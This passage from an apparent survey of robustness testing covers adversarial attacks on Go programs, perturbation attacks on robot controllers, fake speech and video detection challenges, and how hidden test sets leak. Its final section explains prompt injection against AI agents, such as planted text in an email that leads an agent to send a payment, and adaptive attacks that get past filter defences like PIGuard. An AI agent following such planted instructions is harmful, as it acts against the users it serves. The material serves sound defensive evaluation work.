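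The attacker's compute also matters, because a failed attack may just mean that the attacker's training stopped too early. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries in the sequence did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, and anyone who had stopped there might have declared those defenders robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those defenders, even at high search. Training an adversary involves a lot of luck. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip) and then abruptly learned a strategy that worked. The fresh adversary had stalled when its training ended after 1,401 GPU-days, and nobody knows whether more training would have helped.

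The percentages in the compute column somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage. In the "less than 5% of the defender's compute" comparison, about three quarters of the defender's compute went into teaching the 2022 KataGo to play Go rather than hardening it against attacks. The nine rounds of hardening, including the eight adversaries they required, took about 4,400 GPU-days, and the fresh adversary took about a third of that. However, a new attacker rarely has to start from scratch. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, under 1% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo.

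Training a Go program to beat a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new attack. Across the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A defender with a complete list of attacks could probably learn to beat them all with a modest amount of compute.

### Replacing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this weakness.

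Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch by self-play. It beat professional players in two games out of three, and they estimate that with enough search it plays at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary, which amateurs can beat and which was not trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A fine-tuned adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It also worked well against a convolutional network trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

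Tseng and colleagues isolated the flaw using a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning and that contains a cyclic group. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

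The attack on the transformer used more than four times as much compute as training the transformer did, if the original adversary's training is included, though the fine-tuning alone used less. This result is therefore weak evidence about training-compute robustness, but good evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

### Why new versions of the attack keep working

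A person who knows how to answer one cyclic attack can answer the rest, even though the rings vary in size and position and the groups inside them vary in shape. KataGo seems to learn each variant more or less separately. Wu gives a plausible reason in the Go Magic interview. A group survives if it has two secure internal spaces, called eyes, and a rule of thumb distinguishes real eyes from false ones by the points around them. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary ones.

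The ninth adversary, trained only against the nine-round defender, also won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. The two programs had been trained against different cyclic attacks but still shared a weakness, so the adversary had not merely found a quirk of its own target. An adversary trained against the December 2023 version won just 5% of games against the nine-round defender, so some variants of the attack are more general than others.

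Tseng and colleagues also blame self-play. They suggest that a program whose only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way may never explore certain kinds of position. They reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, having ruled out convolution, and they did not train a Go program by a more varied method to see whether the weakness would disappear. One of the transformer's games against a professional offers some incidental support. The transformer lost after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening sequence, which early versions of KataGo had also misplayed until Wu added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues had left those positions out, and self-play had evidently not made up for the omission.

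They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, or updating the defender while it is under attack. All three seem reasonable, but the paper reports no results for any of them.

In July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release to support transformer models, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and said that the main training run would switch to them for self-play. The 2024 experiments give little reason to expect that the switch alone will fix how KataGo handles cyclic groups. But their newest target was the May 2024 version of KataGo, so they don't show how much compute it would take to beat a 2026 network. In the interview, Wu says that, thanks to hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the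 underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of ring, eye and surrounding group for anyone to write them all down.

### Testing against thousands of attackers

Tseng and colleagues could train only a few new adversaries per defender, which is a small sample when so much depends on luck. Researchers working with smaller systems can train many more. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested agents that control simulated walking and running robots. Their attacker tries to minimize the robot's reward by slightly altering the readings the agent receives about the robot's state, within a fixed limit, rather than by playing against the agent.

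They trained such attackers with three methods. One estimates the value of the agent's actions, another learns directly which false readings to send, and the third picks a harmful action and then looks for readings that will make the agent take it. For each method, Andam and colleagues trained attackers across a large grid of settings, such as the learning rate. Every agent faced 432 attackers of the first type, 600 of the second and 1,296 of the third, or 2,328 in total. Earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200.

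The best attack settings differ from one defence to the next. Andam and colleagues trained six defences, identified the strongest 5% of attack settings against each, and found little overlap between the six sets. Reusing settings tuned on an old defence is therefore likely to make a new one look more robust than it is.

The choice of attack method can be just as misleading. On a simulated two-legged walker, a defence called PA-ATLA had a lowest score of about 4,700 points against attackers that learn to produce false readings directly, while Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, fell to 2,155. Against attackers that estimate action values, PA-ATLA fell to 1,624 and Advis only to 3,190. Each defence easily wins one comparison, but Advis has the better worst-case score across all attackers.

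With this many results per agent, someone has to decide how to summarise them. The mean has an averaging gap, and the minimum depends on a single attacker. Andam and colleagues recommend conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst share of attackers. If $R_{(1)}$ is the agent's reward against its worst attacker, $R_{(2)}$ its reward against the next worst, and so on up to $n$ attackers, then

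$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha n$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and 2,328 attackers, this is the average over roughly the worst 23. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and making it very small gives the minimum.

Suppose one agent earns 5,000 points against each of 95 attackers and nothing against the other 5, while a second earns 4,000 against all 100. The first has the better mean, 4,750 to 4,000, but at $\alpha=0.05$ the first scores 0 and the second 4,000. Andam and colleagues found a similar case when they tested five agents against 432 attackers. The agent with the highest mean and median failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

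The ranking can also depend on $\alpha$. On the two-legged walker, Advis did better than a defence called SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg did better over larger shares. SA-Reg also earned about 6,100 points without an attack, compared with 4,600 for Advis. Advis is therefore the better choice for someone who expects a determined attacker, but probably not for someone who mostly expects faulty sensors.

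The 2,328 attackers are still a limited set drawn from three methods. Andam and colleagues also tested randomly chosen settings and found no attacker stronger than those in their grid, but they tried this with only one attack method and one defence. They used the same full set of attackers to choose each defence's final settings and to report its results, so the published scores are likely to be somewhat too high. This is much less serious than tuning against stored attackers, because the attackers were trained afresh against each agent.

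Testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per simulated robot, which a university can manage. The same approach is not feasible for Go. Training the fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, so training 2,328 of them would take more than 3 million GPU-days, about 80 times what it took to train the May 2024 KataGo.

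## Detecting fake speech and video from unseen generators

Training fresh attackers against every defence takes a lot of computation, so people who test detectors of fake speech and video usually collect fakes from many generators, the programs that make them, and leave the fakes from some generators out of the training data. The longest-running example is ASVspoof, a series of challenges that began in 2015. Entrants build detectors to protect automatic speaker verification, which a bank might use to recognise customers by voice. Researchers call each way of making fake speech an attack, although most of these, unlike attacks on image classifiers, don't search for the weaknesses of a particular detector.

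### Equal error rate

A detector gives each recording a score for how genuine it seems and accepts the recording if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector accepts fewer fakes but rejects more genuine recordings. The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes that the detector accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings that it rejects. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. If a detector accepts 50 of 1,000 fakes and rejects 5 of 100 genuine recordings at the same threshold, its equal error rate is 5%.

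The equal error rate is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. But the scorer finds the threshold by looking at the right answers, which a bank can't do. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal error rate of 2.59% for the best detector in the category that allowed outside training data. That figure didn't reveal that, at a threshold fixed beforehand, the same detector accepted every fake because all its scores were above the threshold. The organisers had encouraged entrants to submit scores suited to a fixed threshold but hadn't required it. Rescaling the scores would fix the problem without changing the ranking.

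### Five known methods and five unknown ones

The first ASVspoof challenge used ten methods of making fake speech, seven that convert one person's voice into another's and three that synthesise speech from text. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019), entrants received labelled examples of five methods for training and development, and the final test contained unlabelled examples of all ten. The organisers released the answers after the deadline for submitting scores.

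The table gives the average equal error rate of the five best entries.

| Entry | Five known methods | Five unknown methods | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408% | 2.013% | 1.211% |
| B | 0.008% | 3.922% | 1.965% |
| C | 0.058% | 4.998% | 2.528% |
| D | 0.003% | 5.231% | 2.617% |
| E | 0.041% | 5.347% | 2.694% |

All five entries did much worse on the unknown methods than on the known ones. Entry D was almost perfect on the known methods but wrong about one time in 19 on the unknown ones. Entry A, the winner, had the highest error of the five on known methods, so a test on those methods alone would have ranked it last.

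That reversal may partly reflect how the five entries were chosen. They are in the table because of their average over all ten methods, so an entry that did relatively badly on the known half could only get there by doing well on the unknown half. The unknown methods may also have been harder for any detector. The gap between the two columns is good evidence that the known methods were a poor guide to the unknown ones, but weaker evidence that fitting to the known methods did harm.

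The five known methods were also slightly less varied than that number suggests, because two were the same speech synthesiser, adapted to the target speaker with 20 recordings in one case and 40 in the other.

### Variants that were harder than new methods

The 2019 challenge had six known attacks and 11 unknown ones. The final test used two of the known attacks and all the unknown ones. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the results, divided the unknown attacks further. Many speech generators have two main parts, an acoustic model that works out what the speech should sound like and a waveform generator that turns this into audio. Varied attacks had one part that also appeared in the training data, while wholly unknown attacks had two new parts.

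The five best entries did about as well on wholly unknown attacks as on known ones, and sometimes better, although one would expect the wholly unknown attacks to be the hardest to detect. Their results on varied attacks ranged widely. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly unknown generators may leave traces similar to those of the known ones, or that there is something peculiar about the varied attacks. In the second case, detectors may be overfitting to known attacks so closely that a slight adjustment to one can get past them.

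One attack, A17, accounts for much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that variants are harder in general. A17 converts a voice by modifying the original waveform directly. That might leave fewer traces than building the audio from scratch, though the challenge didn't test this explanation.

The result does show that a new name is a poor definition of "unseen". A generator with a new name can leave familiar traces, or very different ones even if it shares half its parts with a known generator. The definition should depend on how different the fakes look to a detector, which is roughly what Mintun and colleagues tried to measure for image corruptions.

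ASVspoof 5 has a similar problem. It used eight attacks for training, eight for development and 16 for the final test, and no attack appears in more than one group. But according to the organisers' list, eight of the 16 test attacks use or build on a generator from the development set. One is a variant of ToucanTTS, a speech synthesiser, and another is ToucanTTS followed by Malafide, a filter designed to fool detectors. This makes the test attacks more familiar, though not necessarily easier to detect. Contributors of the development and test attacks had tuned their generators against stand-in detectors, so the attacks were stronger than in earlier years.

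### One attack and the overall score

The main score in 2019 combined the mistakes of the detector with those of the speaker-verification system it protects. If $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejects and $P_{\text{fa}}$ the share of fakes that it accepts, the score is

$$\min_{\tau}\frac{C_0+C_1P_{\text{miss}}(\tau)+C_2P_{\text{fa}}(\tau)}{C_0+\min(C_1,C_2)}$$

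where $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. $C_0$ is the cost of speaker-verification errors that would remain even with a perfect detector. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the cost of the detector's own two kinds of mistake. A score of 1 means that the detector is no more useful than one that accepts everything or rejects everything.

| System | All attacks together | A17, the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.069 | 0.442 |
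| Second place | 0.110 | 0.778 |
| Third place | 0.133 | 0.880 |
| Best detector that wasn't a combination | 0.156 | 0.991 |
| Organisers' simpler baseline | 0.261 | 0.657 |
| Perfect detector | 0.063 | 0.422 |

A17 was the worst attack for every system here. The best single detector easily beat the baseline overall but was almost useless against A17, where the baseline did much better. This is an averaging gap, because the overall score doesn't show this failure, and an attacker who knew about it would use A17.

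Nautsch and colleagues point out that even the winner's score was over six times worse on A17 than overall. That comparison exaggerates the winner's weakness, because a perfect detector would also have scored 0.422 on A17. The second-placed entry is a better example. Overall, it left about 5% of the detection cost that a perfect detector would have removed, but on A17 it left 62%.

How much A17 matters depends on what the detector is for. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that A17 was the hardest attack to detect but the least effective at fooling the speaker-verification system, whose equal error rate under it was only 3.92%. Another attack pushed that rate to almost 65%, but detectors caught it easily. A17 is therefore little threat to a bank that also verifies the speaker's identity, but more of a threat to a website that only checks whether a recording is fake.

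### Simulated and real replays

ASVspoof 2019 had a second contest on replay attacks. In a replay attack, a fraudster records a genuine speaker and plays the recording to the microphone. The organisers simulated the rooms and loudspeakers. They also hid some real replays recorded at three sites in the test set, but did not count them in the ranking.

The five best individual detectors had equal error rates between 0.5% and 1.7% on the simulated replays, and between 20% and 41% on the real ones. One of the organisers' two baselines had a rate of 11.0% on the simulated replays and 12.7% on the real ones. It beat all five detectors on the real recordings, although it had been far behind them on the official test.

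This is stronger evidence of a Goodhart effect than the 2015 results, because the unfitted baseline shows that the real replays weren't harder for every detector. But two baselines are a small control group, and the other one's error rate rose from 13.5% to 29.4%. Nautsch and colleagues think the main cause was background noise, which the real recordings had and the simulated ones didn't. If so, the simulation had a coverage gap, and performance fell most for the detectors fitted most closely to the simulation.

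### The 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge

In 2020, Facebook, now Meta, ran a much larger contest on videos in which a program had swapped one person's face for another's. 2,114 teams trained detectors on about 119,000 clips. A public leaderboard ranked the detectors on 4,000 hidden clips, and a private test on 10,000 other clips decided the prizes.

Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports a best public score of 82.56% and a winning private score of 65.18%. These scores belong to different entries, so the 17-point gap does not measure one detector's drop. The private winner, Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four prizewinners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

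It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Meta's announcement calls them accuracy, while the dataset page by Facebook calls the same figures average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine videos. The contest itself used neither. It ranked entries by log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and

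$$e^{-0.42798}=0.6518$$

The match to four digits is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 65.18% is probably the log loss in another form, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to correct answers. The figure is also unlikely to be average precision, because *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models reached an average precision of 75.3% on the harder half of the private test alone.

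That harder half consisted of real and fake videos from the internet, while the other half consisted of new clips like those Facebook had made for training. Dolhansky and colleagues report the winners' log loss on each half. Lower is better, and a detector that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake scores 0.693.

| Entry | Facebook's own clips | Internet videos | Whole private test |
|---|---|---|---|
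| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

If the 82.56% is also a converted log loss, the public leader had a log loss of about 0.192. The five winners averaged 0.190 on the private clips that resembled Facebook's own, so performance hardly dropped on those clips. That average is slightly optimistic because the winners were chosen by their private test scores, and the two tests also used slightly different effects and generators. Even so, nearly all of the gap between 83% and 65% seems to come from the internet videos. The training clips did not cover such videos well, and overfitting to the public leaderboard was probably a minor problem.

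Measured by log loss on the internet videos, the winners were barely better than a detector that always outputs 50%, and NTechLab did worse than that. But log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the best models still ranked fakes above genuine videos fairly well.

Meta stressed how much the ranking changed, whereas Dolhansky and colleagues found that detectors with good public scores tended to have good private ones. Both are right. Many entries were no better than guessing, so even a rough test could separate them from the good ones, and the winner who had been 37th on the public leaderboard was still in the top 2% of teams. Small differences decided the order among the leaders, and the public test didn't measure performance on internet videos. A public leaderboard like this is useful for finding the 50 best detectors but not for choosing among them.

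### Three more recent challenges

The 2025 SAFE challenge tested detectors of wholly synthetic video. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers used 13 generators and showed entrants results for only six. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing scores 0.5. The top five teams averaged 0.94 on the six public generators and 0.84 on the seven private ones. The organisers also split the genuine videos into public and private sources, and the teams averaged 0.89 on both.

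The choice of generators could explain part of the difference. The public six all start from an image and a text description, while three of the private ones work in other ways, such as animating a person to match an audio track. But going by the five teams' scores, the four private generators that do start from an image and text also averaged about 0.84. One of them, from the company Runway, was easier to detect than any of the public six. As with speech in 2019, withholding a generator didn't by itself make it hard to detect.

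Trapeznikov and colleagues were impressed by how well detectors transferred to new generators, and mention DASH, a team that trained on fakes from just one. DASH scored 0.95 on the public generators but 0.81 on the private ones, while a team that trained on more than 45 generators went from 0.93 to 0.91. Four teams shared some details of their training, and they differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only weak evidence that training on a variety of generators helps. DASH's drop does suggest that the public score was a poor way to judge the single-generator approach.

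Ordinary handling of the videos lowered detection scores about as much as a new generator did. In a second task, compressing the videos again with the common H.264 format reduced the top teams' average score from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming them off a screen reduced it to 0.62.

A challenge on detecting fake environmental sounds, such as alarms and gunshots, ran from September to November 2025, with one track for new generators and another for a new kind of generation. The first track withheld three generators from training, but these made sounds from text or from other sounds, as the training generators did. The second track tested sounds made to match a video. Entrants weren't told about this kind of generation but received a few examples, which made up 1% of the development data.

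*ESDD 2026* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the plan for the challenge, reports that the stronger baseline had an equal error rate of 0.10% on familiar generators and 13.20% on the withheld ones in the first track. It did no worse on the new kind of generation, at 12.48%. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entries reached 0.30% and 0.25%.

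However, the new kind of generation wasn't entirely new, because one of its two generators, DiffFoley, had supplied the few development examples. The stronger baseline's error averaged about 12%, but it was 2.97% on DiffFoley and 17.01% on the other generator, FoleyCrafter. The same baseline did worse on TangoFlux, a text-to-sound generator from the first track, with an error of 19.00%. The easiest attack in the first track came from AudioLDM 2, which was also in the training data. The organisers counted this attack as unseen because the test used AudioLDM 2 to transform sounds instead of making them from text. Unlike A17, this variant of a known generator was easy to detect.

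The third challenge, NTIRE 2026, tested detectors of swapped or manipulated faces in degraded images (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*). The organisers gave entrants the test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the seven best entries themselves on 1,000 private images, which included an additional way of making fakes and two additional kinds of degradation.

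| Team | AUC, first test | AUC, private test |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 |

Hopf and colleagues saw no major change in the ranking, so they don't suspect anyone of training on the test images. That seems fair, since only the top three changed places. But all seven scored lower on the private test, by half a point to 8 points, and the team with the best first score came third. The private test was designed to be harder, so the lower scores aren't evidence of cheating. They do mean that the first scores overstated how well most of these detectors handle new degradations, and by different amounts for detectors that had looked equally good.

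### How a hidden test leaks

A test stays held out only if entrants can't learn much about it before the final ranking. The challenges protected their tests in different ways.

| Challenge | Access to the test | Feedback before the end | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Entrants ran their own detectors and sent in scores | Four tries a day on part of the test | One try on the whole test |
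| Deepfake Detection Challenge | None; entrants sent in code | Leaderboard on 4,000 other clips | Two entries per team on 10,000 new clips |
| SAFE | None; entrants sent in detectors | Three tries a day on the public part | The whole test, including the public part |
| Environmental sound | Unlabelled clips | Eleven weeks of scores on part of the test | Three tries per track on the whole test |
| NTIRE 2026 | Unlabelled images for 24 hours | Scores on 100 separate images | One try, then a private test for the top seven |

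Handing out unlabelled files is the weakest protection, because people can label them by hand and train on them. Hopf and colleagues say they couldn't rule this out for their first test, so they added the private one. Running entrants' code on the organisers' computers is safer. SAFE also cut the network connection so that no detector could send the videos out. Facebook also checked for training on YouTube videos, which its rules banned. It added the logos of YouTube deepfake channels to genuine clips only, so that a detector that had learned to associate those logos with fakes would mislabel the clips.

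Feedback on submissions leaks information about the test set even when the files stay hidden. The crudest way to extract it is to change the answer for one clip and resubmit. If the organisers report an exact score, the change in score reveals that clip's label.

Honest entrants leak information too, simply by keeping whatever scores best. Suppose a team submits $k$ equally good versions of a detector, each right about a share $p$ of the time, to a test of $n$ clips. By luck, the best of them will on average score above its true accuracy by up to about

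$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

With 85% accuracy, 2,000 clips and 100 tries, the formula gives a gain of 2.4 percentage points. The real gain is usually smaller because versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes. Limiting submissions has only a modest effect. Cutting 100 tries to 10 lowers the gain to 1.7 points, while keeping 100 tries and using four times as many clips halves it to 1.2 points.

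Luck of this size could easily reorder the top of a leaderboard, but it can't explain a fall of 10 points or more. Entrants can also use feedback to redesign their detectors, which could have a larger effect. SAFE reported a separate score for each public generator under a false name, so a team could see that its detector was failing on one generator and keep changing the detector until the score improved, without learning which generator it was.

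The final test should therefore contain nothing that has already produced feedback. The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the private test at NTIRE met this standard. SAFE didn't quite, because its final score included the six public generators. In the first track of the environmental-sound challenge, entrants got feedback for 11 weeks on 2,000 clips, which were a random half of the 4,000 in the final test. Yin and colleagues chose this overlap to keep the two sets similar. They limited the last phase to three tries to prevent tuning on the test, but entrants had already been able to tune on half of it. Their plan also named the three withheld generators, so they had to trust entrants to obey its ban on training with them.

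### Whether to keep the test secret

Developers can overfit their detectors to whatever feedback they get, even when a benchmark includes a secret test. This can be detected only once someone runs the detectors on that test. If the organisers keep reusing the secret test and publishing the scores, developers will gradually overfit to it too. This overfitting is hard to spot because outsiders can't examine the data or build a similar test for comparison.

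Keeping test data private also makes results harder to explain. Dolhansky and colleagues planned to release only the half of their private test that resembled the training clips. The harder half, made up of internet videos, stayed private, so other researchers can't check what made it hard. Hopf and colleagues say their private test had one more way of making fakes and two more degradations, but they don't name them, so readers can't judge how new the test material was.

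An alternative is to publish the method and make fresh test cases each time. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that forecast quantities such as electricity demand. Many of these programs have trained on so much public data that they may have already seen the test series. *TS-Fault* therefore adds faults to the data at the time of the test, such as a sensor failure that spreads to other readings, and controls when each fault starts, how long it lasts and how severe it is. Memorising the original series doesn't mean a program has memorised the faulty version. The test can also hold back some combinations of fault settings. The forecaster with the second-lowest error on clean data performed worst under these faults.

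This protects against memorised answers better than against deliberate training. The code is public and there are only four types of fault, so developers could generate millions of examples and train on them, as they could with the public attacks in ImageNet-UA. A secret test makes such training harder, at least the first time the test is used.

The two approaches can be combined if each secret test is used once and then published. ASVspoof comes close to this, having released its data after past challenges and made new attacks for later ones. Two detector designs that had done well on its earlier data served as baselines for ASVspoof 5. Even after Wang and colleagues trained them on the new training set, the detectors had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The new generators only partly explain these rates, because the organisers also replaced studio recordings with ones made on ordinary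 people's devices.

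## Language-model defences tested on fixed lists of attacks

For years, researchers usually tested language-model defences on a fixed public list of attack texts, and a defence could do well by learning to recognise those texts. Some researchers now publish a method and generate new cases for each run, much as Zhao and colleagues do when testing forecasting programs.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read while working for the user. This is called an indirect injection, as opposed to a direct one, which comes from the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages, move money or delete files.

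Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but it isn't enough against an indirect injection because, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the user still has a legitimate task to finish. A test of an agent should therefore measure at least the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) and utility (the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes). A defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but completes none of the user's tasks.

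### Why stored lists became the usual test

Image researchers had projected gradient descent, a fairly reliable search that took little compute. Text has no equally good method, because words can't shift by small amounts as pixels can, and a slight change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the automated attacks on language models as slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune. One well-known gradient-based attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

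Skilled human attackers often do better, but they are also expensive. So researchers reused collections of attack texts that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget. A list costs little to run, and everyone who uses it runs the same test. But its attacks are fixed, so it has the same weakness as the stored adversaries in Go.

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is a common choice for testing agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes it as a simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat, with over 900 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The injection is placed where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. A program then checks the state of the simulation, for example whether any money moved, so nobody has to judge the agent's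 answer. The simulation responds to whatever the agent does, but the standard attack uses the same hand-written template every time.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported retests of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they reached rates above 90% against most of the 12. The gap between the original and retested rates was as large as in the earlier retests of image defences.

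Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, and they warn that their figures aren't comparable between defences. They allowed themselves a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much computation it would take. Their results show that the original scores greatly overstated the defences' robustness, but they don't measure how often an attacker with less time and money would succeed.

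### AutoDojo and fresh injections for each defence

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the resources needed for adaptive testing enough to make it practical for routine use. Their benchmark keeps AgentDojo's simulations but replaces the standard injection with one written for the agent and defence being tested.

The attacker has a goal $g$, such as getting the agent to send a payment, and can insert one text $x$ into a document. Many different user requests might lead the agent to read that document. If $\mathbb{C}$ is the set of those requests, the score of the text is

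$$S_{\mathbb{C}}(x)=\sum_{c\in\mathbb{C}}\mathbf{1}\big[g\text{ is performed in case }c\mid x\big]$$

The text's score is the number of requests in which the agent makes the payment. If 16 requests lead to the document and the agent makes the payment in five of them, the score is 5. The attacker can't tailor the text to one request, which is realistic for somebody who posts a page and waits.

A separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts with some existing injections ranked by score. It suggests why some may have scored higher than others and writes a new one, which AutoDojo runs against the defended agent and adds to the ranking. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new injection. AutoDojo never gives the attacking model the agent's reasoning or identifies the defence in place.

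The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They were tested on 389 attack cases from three of AgentDojo's four simulations. Utility is the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Kind | Utility | Attack success, static | Attack success, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
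| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

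PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0% of the new ones. The new texts did slightly worse than the standard text against an agent with no defence, so they weren't stronger in general. The rise in successful attacks was specific to certain defences, mainly the three filters that had done well on the fixed list. This looks like a Goodhart effect, although Ma and colleagues didn't measure how closely the filters' training data resembled AgentDojo's standard text.

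AutoDojo's figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because its rules don't allow it to return any of the injections it started from. A real attacker would use a starting injection or a new one, whichever worked better, so the higher figure in the two attack columns is the better guide to each defence.

PIGuard's 28.0% is also an average of very different results: 56.3% in the bank, 15.2% in the team chat and 8.6% in the travel service. In the bank, AutoDojo succeeded 67.4% of the time with no defence, so PIGuard, despite its perfect static score, prevented only about a sixth of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

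Attacks tended to succeed more often when the user left more of the decision to the document. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything, 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 54.2% when the document determined what to do. The last figure comes from only 24 cases and four user tasks. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, two of the three simulations showed the same pattern.

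### When the model deserves the credit

A low attack success rate can come from the model behind the agent, even if the defence contributes nothing. Ma and colleagues ran the standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases, or one in 389. Any defence added to that agent therefore starts with a nearly perfect score against that attack.

A defence's score means little unless the same table gives the undefended rate. PromptGuard had a static attack success rate of 0.0% on Haiku, which would look excellent in a paper that tested nothing else, but the standard attack succeeded against the undefended agent only 0.3% of the time. ProtectAI's filter did slightly worse on Haiku than no defence, at 2.8%. On GPT-4o-mini, PromptGuard's rate was 54.2%, barely below the undefended agent's 58.6%.

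Adaptive results depend just as much on the choice of model. PIGuard's 28.0% was for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Its AutoDojo rate was lower with newer models, at 5.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% for Haiku. AutoDojo succeeded against Haiku in only 1.8% of cases even without a defence. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the largest model in the study, PIGuard allowed 0.0% of standard attacks and 8.2% of new ones, but it cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Someone running an agent on that model might well consider the lost utility a bigger problem than the attacks.

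### PIArena and the change of benchmark

Even without an adaptive attack, a defence that works on one fixed list of attacks can fail on another. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a platform that runs defences on many benchmarks. They found that several defences worked on one benchmark but did almost nothing on another.

The table gives the success rates of attacks fixed in advance. Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP use general tasks such as classification and summarising, and the other four involve agents.

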